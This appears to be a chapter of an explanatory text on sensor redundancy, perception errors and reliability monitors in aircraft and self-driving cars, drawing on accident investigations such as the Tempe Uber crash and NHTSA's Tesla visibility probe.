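The calculated failure rate of a redundant system depends heavily on whether its units fail independently. If two units each fail once in about 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If 5% of failures have a cause that disables both units, both will fail in the same hour about once in 630,000 hours.

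Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two sensors failed together on a different Airbus model, an A320. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, and on 27 November 2008 the airline's pilots took off from Perpignan in southern France to check the plane's systems. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the plane with high-pressure water, probably without properly sealing the gaps around the angle-of-attack sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's report.

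Water got into at least two of the three sensors. At an altitude of about 10 kilometres, it froze on their internal bearings, which the vane heaters did not warm. The vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which are normal angles for cruising. BEA's *Information Sheet I* notes that the two sensors did not move for the rest of the flight. Because their readings differed by only half a degree, any two-out-of-three vote would have rejected the working sensor once the true angle rose.

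The pilots then slowed the aircraft at about 1,200 metres to check that its stall protection would cut in, although the procedure required at least 3,000 metres. The captain pulled the stick fully back and waited, but the protection could not activate because the frozen readings stayed near 4 degrees. The third sensor set off a separate stall warning, but by then the aircraft had slowed to 183 km/h with its nose 18.6 degrees up. The automatic trim had also moved the stabiliser fully nose-up, and the captain never reset it. The recording ended 62 seconds after the warning began, and all seven people on board died.

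Comparing the angle-of-attack readings with airspeed could have exposed the frozen pair. A wing's lift grows with the square of the airspeed and, up to the stall, with the angle of attack. During the check the aircraft slowed from 309 to 183 km/h. At the same angle, the wing would have produced only (183/309)², or about 35%, of its original lift, so it needed a much larger angle to carry the same weight. Two angle readings that do not change during such a manoeuvre are almost certainly wrong, even if they agree.

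Disagreement between sensors can also be misleading. As the aircraft rolled and pitched violently after the stall, the airspeed readings diverged. The flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched off the automatic trim, so the crew had to move the stabiliser by hand.

### The 2024 Superjet crash

A Sukhoi Superjet 100 belonging to the Russian airline Gazpromavia crashed on 12 July 2024, about six minutes after leaving a maintenance plant near Moscow, killing all three crew members. The Interstate Aviation Committee's final report, released in July 2025, traces the accident to a maintenance mistake. According to a translation in AeroInside's *Gazpromavia SU95 near Moscow on Jul 12th 2024*, workers had mixed up the mounting plates of the left and right angle-of-attack sensors, so both main air data systems gave angle-of-attack readings that were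 too high.

A sister aircraft had a similar problem two months earlier, after work at the same plant. One sensor's reading jumped to 7.2 degrees during the take-off run, while the other two stayed near zero. The crew got alerts, switched to the backup air data computer and completed the flight safely. On the aircraft that crashed, the readings from both main systems jumped at the same point in the take-off run, to 3.8 and 4.8 degrees, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site.

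A warning about disagreeing air data appeared and disappeared about 20 times, but it concerned airspeed. The pilots compared the speeds on their displays, found them similar and continued. FlightGlobal's *Wrongly-maintained Superjet’s behaviour misled crew before overspeed and fatal dive* reports that investigators believe the crew suspected a speed fault rather than a highly improbable angle-of-attack discrepancy.

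Shortly afterwards, the aircraft was flying level at about 1,500 metres with its nose 5 to 6 degrees up. In level flight through calm air, the angle of attack is roughly the same as the nose angle. The sensors showed between 10 and 13.5 degrees, at least 4 degrees too high. But their readings differed by only a degree or two, so they would have passed the 5.5-degree comparison in the redesigned MCAS. A comparison with the nose angle could have revealed the error, and so could a check on the runway, where the angle of attack should have been close to zero.

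When the crew retracted the flaps, the false angle reached the limit for the stall protection, which pushed the nose down. The captain briefly stopped the descent, but the aircraft then went too fast, and a second protection extended panels on the wings to slow it. The panels reduced lift and tended to raise the nose, so the stall protection pushed it down again. The captain held the stick fully back for the last 28 seconds, but the elevators stayed 6 degrees down. Investigators concluded that the accident resulted from both protections working at the same time, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100-95LR near Apraksino*.

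The crew also had no checklist for this failure. The manufacturer has since added one to the flight manual, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024), the investigators' official page on the accident. Two days after the crash, the manufacturer also told airlines to avoid letting one mechanic replace more than one angle-of-attack sensor on the same aircraft. This takes little effort and removes a shared cause of failure that extra sensors would not, although two mechanics following the same unclear instructions could still make the same mistake.

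### Deliberate interference

An attacker can also make several sensors fail at once. Past failure rates are a poor guide to this risk, because the attacker can choose where and when to interfere and may know which checks the machine performs.

Satellite positioning is the most exposed to interference because its signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them in radio noise, and spoofing replaces them with fake signals that produce a false position or time. A second receiver on the same roof picks up the same noise or fake signals. Six countries around the Baltic reported to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. In April it affected more than a quarter of the flights in the region. Airliners have other ways to navigate, so most of these flights continued normally, but their crews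 had less to fall back on if something else failed.

Jamming is usually easy to notice because the position disappears. To detect spoofing, software can compare the satellite position with the car's movement. If the position jumps 100 metres in 0.1 seconds while the wheels and inertial sensors show a steady 20 m/s, the position is false. A slow false shift is harder to catch because positions calculated from inertial sensors also drift, so a check that used only those sensors would have to tolerate a shift as large as their drift. Adding wheel speeds reduces this tolerance, and matching lidar or camera data to a stored map reduces it much further without relying on satellites. A drone over open water has no landmarks to match, so it may have to restrict its movements when its position becomes doubtful.

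Receivers can also check who sent a signal. In July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites began an operational service that adds a cryptographic signature to their navigation data. The signature makes false data much harder to pass off as genuine, but it cannot stop jamming, and it remains valid when someone records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it.

Lidar is vulnerable because it also detects light from other lasers, which can create returns from objects that do not exist or hide the returns from real ones. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on a moving car, whereas most earlier experiments had used stationary equipment. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the attack hid an object from the lidar in at least 96% of attempts until the car was 20 metres away. With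 the latency and hard braking assumed earlier, a car that first detects an obstacle at that distance hits it at about 39 km/h.

The specialists who gave this demonstration could aim at the car continuously and knew how its lidar scanned. They also tested only what one sensor could detect. The same method would not hide the object from a camera or radar, which is an argument for combining sensor types, although some developers rely on cameras alone.

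A sticker or printed patch can make a camera's recognition program misread a sign or overlook it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercially available cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did much worse than in the original laboratory tests. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so a patch has to hide the sign at every distance. This memory also makes false signs a bigger problem, because the car may keep responding to one after a single mistaken detection. A map of the expected signs helps against both hidden and false signs, but becomes unreliable when roadworks change the signs.

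Any rule for combining the sensors involves a tradeoff between false alarms and misses. If the car brakes whenever its camera, lidar or radar detects an obstacle, anyone who can fool one of them can make it stop in traffic. If it brakes only when at least two sensors detect an obstacle, a false object in the lidar data alone won't stop it, but it may not brake for a real pedestrian whom only the camera detects. As with an isolated radar echo, the car can compromise by slowing gently until a second sensor confirms the obstacle.

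These checks also require separate results to compare. If a single learned network combines the camera, lidar and radar data and outputs only one list of objects, a corrupted camera image can distort the whole list even when the lidar and radar are working. Developers can keep a separate detector for each sensor alongside the combined one, but this takes more computing and creates more disagreements to resolve.

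## Recognising objects and predicting where they will go

The car must determine whether an object 50 metres ahead is a van, a cyclist or a fallen branch, because each is likely to move differently. A distance reading doesn't contain this information, so most systems use a learned component called a detector to label objects.

### From sensor readings to labelled objects

To train a detector, people draw a box around each object in thousands of recorded scenes and name the object. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its boxes and labels come close to the human ones.

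A camera image reaches the network as a grid of brightness values, and a lidar scan as a set of points in space. The network's early layers pick out simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones such as wheels or legs. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a common approach in which the network then scores many overlapping regions for the presence of an object. Several regions usually score well for the same object, so the software keeps the highest-scoring one and removes those that overlap it. It also discards regions that score below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

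The detector's final output is a list of objects, each with a label, a confidence score and a box giving its position, size and heading. Some detectors also estimate speed and attach a variance to each number, which a Kalman filter can use.

### Why a score of 0.9 does not mean 90%

Confidence scores lie between 0 and 1 because the network's last step squeezes its output into that range. Nothing in that step ensures that 90% of the objects scored 0.9 are real. To check, engineers group detections with similar scores and count how many are correct. If 1,000 detections score about 0.9 and only 750 are correct, the detector is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each group:

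calibration error = sum over groups of (share of detections) × |average score − fraction correct|

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured this error for a camera detector and a lidar detector, first on ordinary city driving and then on the same data with artificial corruptions. They also tried recalibration, which replaces each score with the fraction of similar detections that proved correct on a separate set of data:

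| Calibration error | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, original scores | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary data, recalibrated | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Corrupted data, original scores | 13.0% | 22.5% |
| Corrupted data, recalibrated | 7.4% | 7.1% |

Recalibration works best when the road resembles the data engineers used to set it up. Beemelmanns and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the scores when an object is unfamiliar to the network. On corrupted data, it lowered the error only slightly, to about 7%. It helped more when they set up the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, with an error of 3.6% versus 5.1% for ordinary recalibration.

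Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores describe only the objects the detector found. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which a detector tested on unfamiliar data went wrong mainly by missing objects. It also cites an experiment in which recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

### Joining detections into tracks

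A single frame doesn't show where a pedestrian is going, so tracking software links detections over time. According to *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026), most open-source 3D trackers still do this as a separate step after detection. For each existing track, a Kalman filter predicts where the object should be now. A matching program then pairs the new detections with these predictions to minimise the total mismatch. Each matched detection updates its track, and an unmatched one may start a new track.

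Matching is hardest when objects are close together. If two pedestrians pass each other in opposite directions, the software may swap them, which engineers call an identity switch. It will then calculate that both have turned round.

The software must also decide when to delete a track that no longer has matching detections. If it deletes the track too early, it loses track of a person who has walked behind a parked car, and if it waits too long, it keeps braking for someone who has left. *CLIFT* (2026) cites evidence that the rules for deleting tracks can matter more than the matching method. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

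Losing track of an object does harm even after it reappears, because the software has to estimate the object's speed again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead vanished from the sensor data for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller then treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, enough time for a car at 20 m/s to travel 12 metres. Of the runs, 27.3% ended in a collision.

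### Why ten looks are not ten independent chances

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next, because successive frames are nearly identical and whatever caused the first miss is likely still present. A shared cause can make several sensors fail together in a similar way. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in ten successive frames only once in 10 billion cases. But if one pedestrian in 100 is someone the network cannot recognise at all, perhaps because of a bulky costume, the chance of ten misses in a row is at least 1 in 100.

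Whether errors repeat depends on what causes them. *The missing link* (2021) treats position errors caused by rain as independent, because the drops differ each time, but treats errors caused by a car's reflective surface as likely to recur.

Motro and Ghosh show how much the assumption matters. In one recording, a lidar detector lost a distant car for three frames. Suppose the tracker was 99.9% sure that the car existed, and that the detector normally misses 5% of the time. If the misses are independent, the probability that the car is still there falls to

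0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11

If the tracker instead assumes that one miss makes another more likely, the probability falls only to 0.875.

False alarms persist too. In another recording, the detector repeatedly mistook what seems to have been a jumble of a bicycle, a signpost and barrier poles for a vehicle, with a score of only 0.15. In a simplified calculation that treats the false alarms as independent, Motro and Ghosh found that four such detections would raise a tracker's estimated probability of a vehicle to 99.8%. Their tracker keeps a record of objects that may be false, which raised a standard tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Allowing for persistent misses added only 0.2 points with the strong detector and 1.3 with the weaker one.

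An average detection rate doesn't show how long each gap in detection lasts. Two detectors may both find a pedestrian in 90% of frames, but one misses every tenth frame while the other misses a whole second out of every ten. In simulations for *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did.

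### From tracks to predicted paths

The simplest prediction assumes that an object will keep its present speed and direction. A pedestrian 5 metres from the car's path, walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, will reach it in about 3.6 seconds, while the car travels 71 metres. Over several seconds, people turn, stop and react to one another, so most systems also use the road layout and the object's label. For example, a car in a turning lane will probably turn. Learned predictors train on recorded traffic, which shows what each road user did next, and usually produce several possible paths with a probability for each.

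Predictions of where an object will go can fail even when the detector has found the object. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). Nobody was hurt. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same scene, so a second car does not have an independent chance of avoiding it.

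### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 20 m/s with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's own record of what it detected in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

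| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
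| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | – | The operator starts to steer |

The software detected something when the car was still about 107 metres away, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian. A person pushing a bicycle is hard for any detector to classify, and the NTSB said developers should expect such limitations and plan for them.

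The prediction fault was more serious. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was walking across the lanes. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crossing only from their observed movement, and only if the label stayed the same. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing this way.

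In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, the safety engineer Ladkin (2019), commenting on early press coverage, pointed out that this design excluded the most useful rule, which is to avoid anything on a collision course, whatever it is. He thought any decent hazard analysis would have found the problem.

With the latency and hard braking assumed earlier, the car could have stopped if it had recognised the danger about 2 seconds before impact. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, with roughly 22 metres left. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the car needed about 27 metres to stop even with no latency. The prediction fault had therefore delayed recognition until the car could no longer stop in time within Uber's limit.

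The braking rule then delayed and limited the car's response. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second, the software suppressed braking for one second. This gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert. After that second, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

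Uber adopted the rule to avoid false alarms, which can also cause crashes. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. The rule was still badly designed, because it applied the least braking when a collision was most certain.

Removing only the one-second wait might have changed little. If braking had begun 1.2 seconds before the crash but deceleration had increased by only 5 m/s² per second, a car starting from a steady speed would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 38 km/h. Both figures ignore latency and assume she was still in the car's path.

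The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian, but it was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no means of prioritising commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated 20 versions of her movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, the standard car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

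The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been streaming a video on her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber made several changes before it resumed testing in December 2018:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that pedestrians would cross anywhere.
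- It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even if this would only reduce the impact.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

Uber replayed the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the software labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. That version contained other improvements, so the replay does not show which change mattered most. Uber also reported that false alarms did not increase without suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

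### Tracks that do not depend on one label

A tracker can store an object's label as a set of probabilities, separate from its position and speed. If the label changes from 60% bicycle to 60% pedestrian, the object's recorded movement stays the same. *IMM-MOT* (2025) lets one object switch between several motion models. An earlier tracker chose the model from the object's label, so a wrong label could still distort the prediction.

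Newer trackers also confuse objects less often. The one in *Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) made 31.3% fewer identity switches than a 2023 tracker when both used the same detector. But this count gives a mix-up between two parked cars the same weight as one involving a pedestrian in the road. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues instead estimated how much speed a car would lose to each false object, and how hard it would have to brake or swerve for each missed one. In two driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a serious effect.

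### Detecting occupied space

Another approach, the occupancy network, divides the surroundings into small cells and estimates whether each contains something solid before identifying what it is. According to *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026), this helps with overturned vehicles, rubble and other hazards that don't fit a standard label or bounding box.

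The software must estimate how occupied cells are moving, as well as which cells are occupied. Occupancy alone would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because Uber's software already had a category for unknown objects but wrongly treated them as stationary.

Estimates for single cells are also difficult to combine into a probability that the whole path is clear. If each of 1,000 cells is 99.9% likely to be empty and the errors are independent, the chance that all are empty is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If one shared cause produces all the errors, the chance could be as high as 99.9%. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) found a similar problem in camera images. Object detectors do not estimate the probability that a region is empty, and recalibrating their scores for regions of one size did not work for other sizes.

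Some newer networks also fill in areas the sensors cannot see. *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a planner did better in one test with such a network's output than with the human-checked reference data, probably because the network supplied plausible shapes for hidden areas. These shapes may still be wrong, and engineers have no measurements of the hidden areas to check them against.

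### Joint prediction and end-to-end driving

Predicting and planning separately works poorly when road users react to one another. If the car predicts that a driver in the next lane will keep going, it may wait forever to merge, even though the driver would make room if the car began to move over. Joint prediction considers the car's possible paths together with other people's likely responses. The Waymo component that handles both prediction and planning receives learned descriptions of each object as well as readable lists. In *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that engineers cannot simply list everything a good driver needs to know. The learned descriptions can include details such as a pedestrian's posture, but engineers cannot read them directly.

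End-to-end training extends this to the whole chain. The network proposes a path, the training program compares it with what a good driver did, and the correction passes back through every stage, including recognition. How an object affects the path then no longer has to depend on whether it fits a category that an engineer chose. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that the company's older modular software was easier to debug, but that writing human values into it had been really difficult.

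*Senna-2* (2026) trained a network of this kind on about 10,000 hours of human driving and reports fewer collisions than existing methods in simulations built from 256 recorded clips. But collisions are still the main failure of end-to-end systems in simulators where the surrounding traffic can react, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

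The choice of test also affects the result. *WorkIng* (2026) ran two end-to-end planners through simulated highway work zones and found their overall performance too close to separate. The simulation revealed a trade-off between progress and safety. Replaying recorded drives cannot show this trade-off because the recording fixes how far the car gets. Work zones are a problem on real roads too. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars had entered active construction zones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas As Waymo Pauses Freeway Operations This Week*.

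The NTSB could tell recognition faults from prediction faults in the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded a label and a predicted path at each step. If the car had used a network that outputs only steering and braking, investigators could have replayed the crash and altered the scene to see what changed the response, but they could not have looked up whether the network had missed the woman or had detected her and predicted that she would stop.

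Developers are trying to recover some of this information. In September 2026, Nvidia presented a driving model with 34 billion parameters that explains its decisions in words, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese conference report. Engineers shrink it to about 2 billion parameters to run in a car. However, the explanation is also an output of the network and may not match what determined the path. Nvidia therefore runs a conventional driving system alongside the model, and another program chooses between their paths. That program can detect a bad path only if its own information about the road is correct.

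## Detecting when the system can no longer see well enough

Fog can hide a van from a car's camera even when all the software is working. The camera keeps delivering images and the detector keeps listing objects, but the list omits the van. The planning program can't distinguish this list from one produced when no van is there. Developers therefore add monitors, which are programs that estimate how reliable the car's sensors and detectors are at that moment.

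### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Fog droplets scatter light, so distant objects fade into a uniform grey. The fraction of an object's contrast that survives over a distance d is roughly

remaining contrast = e^(−3d/V)

where V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast is left. If the visibility is 60 metres, a van 30 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast and a van 60 metres away keeps 5%. The edges that the network relies on become faint, and its score for the van may drop from 0.9 to 0.3. If the detector discards everything below 0.5, the planning program never receives the low score that would have been a warning.

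Glare destroys detail more abruptly. When low sun shines into the lens, pixels in part of the image reach their maximum value and turn white, hiding whatever is there.

A network can also give a high score to something it has never seen. A typical classifier calculates one number for each label it knows, then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a label = e^(its number) / (sum of e^(number) over all labels)

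If the numbers for van, bicycle and pedestrian are 4, 1 and 1, the probability of a van is 91%. It is also 91% if the numbers are 1, −2 and −2, because only the differences between them matter. A faint shape that provides little evidence for any label can therefore get the same score as a van in full daylight. A loose horse will also get probabilities for van, bicycle and pedestrian that add up to 100%. Developers can add a label for "other", but the network learns that label from examples too, and the horse may not resemble any of them.

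### How monitors detect the problem

The simplest monitors measure the image's contrast and sharpness, count white pixels, and look for patches that stay the same while the car moves, which usually means dirt on the lens. These checks are fast and don't depend on the recognition network. But an average over the whole image can miss a problem in a small, important part of it. A van 2 metres wide and 2.5 metres high, seen from 60 metres, fills only about 0.2% of the image from a camera that covers 60 by 40 degrees. A small patch of glare can hide the van while the rest of the image is clear, so the monitor has to give more weight to the road ahead. Even then, it may raise false alarms, because a snow-covered field can fail a contrast check on a clear day.

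Another kind of monitor measures disagreement among several networks, for example five trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The five usually agree on familiar scenes. If they give an object scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the training data probably did not determine how to classify such an object. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and all five can make the same mistake in fog if their training data contained none.

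Comparing the camera's detections with radar or lidar data avoids some of this, and so can comparing them with a stored map. If the map shows a road sign 80 metres ahead but the camera does not detect it until it is 35 metres away, the camera's current range for signs is about 35 metres. This method does not work on roads without mapped signs.

Detectors of unfamiliar input compare the current image with the training data, usually by using the values that the network calculates in its inner layers. Engineers record the average and spread of each value over the training images, and the detector measures how far the new image's values are from those averages. If two independent values are 3 and 4 standard deviations away, the combined distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The detector classes the image as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a chosen limit.

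However, a monitor that detects unfamiliar images may not detect poor visibility. If the developers included plenty of foggy images in training, fog becomes familiar, so the monitor may not raise an alarm when fog hides everything beyond 30 metres. It may also flag a bus that is easy to recognise because its colour scheme is new.

False alarms are a problem for all these monitors because visibility is good most of the time. Suppose the view is badly degraded in 1 minute out of every 1,000, and a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes and in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Drivers soon learn to ignore a warning like that, and the manufacturer has a reason to make it less intrusive or to raise the threshold, which would make it miss more degraded minutes.

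### Setting an error margin from past errors

Conformal prediction uses the software's past errors to calculate how large a margin to put around its next estimate. It doesn't require understanding how the network works or assuming that its errors follow a bell curve.

Suppose engineers have data from 99 separate encounters with stopped vehicles. They know the true distance in each and did not use any of them to train the software. They record the size of the software's error in each encounter and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, they use the 90th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 1.8 metres and the software now estimates that the van is 50 metres away, the range is 48.2 to 51.8 metres, and cautious planning software brakes as if the van were 48.2 metres away.

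The 90th is the right choice because the new error makes 100 errors in all. If the new encounter comes from the same conditions as the old ones, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the order, from smallest to largest. It stays within the 90th smallest old error if it takes one of the first 90 places, and the chance of that is 90 in 100. In general, with n past errors and a desired coverage c, engineers use the error at position

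k = (n + 1) × c, rounded up

The method also works for labels. For each past case, engineers record how far the network's probability for the correct label fell short of 100%. If the 90th smallest shortfall is 80 percentage points, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 20%. If the network rates an object 55% van, 35% lorry and 10% bicycle, the software labels it "van or lorry", and the car can prepare for both.

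The guarantee of 90% coverage holds only on average across all the conditions in the data. If nine-tenths of the driving is in clear weather and the rest is in fog, coverage could be 95% in clear weather and 45% in fog. The guarantee also averages over the sets of past errors that could have been collected, so the coverage for a particular car may differ from 90%. With 99 past errors, it will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

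Guaranteeing high coverage takes a lot of data. With 99 errors, the method can guarantee at most 99% coverage, by setting the margin to the largest error. For 99.9% it needs at least 999 errors, and they should come from separate encounters, since 999 successive frames of one van are close to a single observation. If a car makes ten distance estimates a second, the error will exceed a 90% margin about once a second on average. A margin on distance also doesn't help with a van that the software missed altogether, because there is no distance estimate to apply it to.

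The method's most serious limit is that it depends on new encounters resembling the old ones. If the errors follow a bell curve and fog triples their size, the 1.8-metre margin covers only 42% of cases, though the software still labels it 90%. The method has no built-in way to detect the change.

Engineers can have the software adjust the margin while the car drives. For example, it could add 9 centimetres whenever an error exceeds the margin and subtract 1 centimetre whenever one doesn't. The margin stops growing or shrinking, on average, when one error in ten exceeds it. But if fog raises the margin needed from 1.8 to 5.4 metres, the software needs at least 40 updates to reach the new margin. At ten updates a second, that takes at least four seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 80 metres. The software also has to find out how wrong each estimate was, which usually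 takes a better measurement from another sensor or from closer up.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The best-documented dispute about a monitor of this kind concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver assistance system that senses the road with cameras alone. The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024).

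By March 2026 NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, and the number of deaths was still one. It closed the first stage of its investigation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. It is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

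When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and to warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating this monitor. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either did not detect ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's files revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the monitor was failing in the same scenes as the detector it was meant to check.

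Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That is a weak result for a fix, because the update might not have prevented even those three, and the analysis gives no reason to expect a difference in the other six. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

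The nine crashes among 3.2 million cars also don't show how often the monitor fails. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. There is also no count of how many times the monitor worked and the driver took over in time.

### From obscured view to human response

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. One of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), breaks the monitor's work into separate intervals. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, NHTSA wants to know how long it takes:

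- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before disengaging. The example car shows why each of these matters. Suppose it is driving at 20 m/s towards the stopped van when low sun blinds the camera 120 metres away. The times below are invented, except that the driver gets the 2.5 seconds that US road designers allow for perception and reaction:

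| Time | Event | Distance to the van |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The sun obscures the camera's view | 120 m |
| 2.0 s | The monitor recognises the problem | 80 m |
| 2.5 s | The system decides to disengage and alerts the driver | 70 m |
| 4.5 s | The system disengages | 30 m |
| 5.0 s | The driver starts to brake hard | 20 m |
| 6.3 s | The car hits the van at 39 km/h | 0 m |

The driver needs 50 metres to react and 28.6 to stop, which leaves 41.4 of the original 120 metres for recognition and the alert. The car covers that distance in about 2.1 seconds at 20 m/s, but recognition and the alert take 2.5 seconds in this example. A driver who was already watching the road might see the van without an alert, but the same glare may be in the driver's eyes.

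The car's actions before the driver responds can matter more than the alert. If it slowed gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment of recognition, it would be travelling at 14 m/s, 29 metres from the van, when the driver started to brake. It would then stop 15 metres short.

None of this helps if the system never recognises the problem, because every later interval starts from that moment. NHTSA therefore also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Any manufacturer would find this hard to answer from its own logs, since the monitor will have recorded nothing unusual on those occasions.

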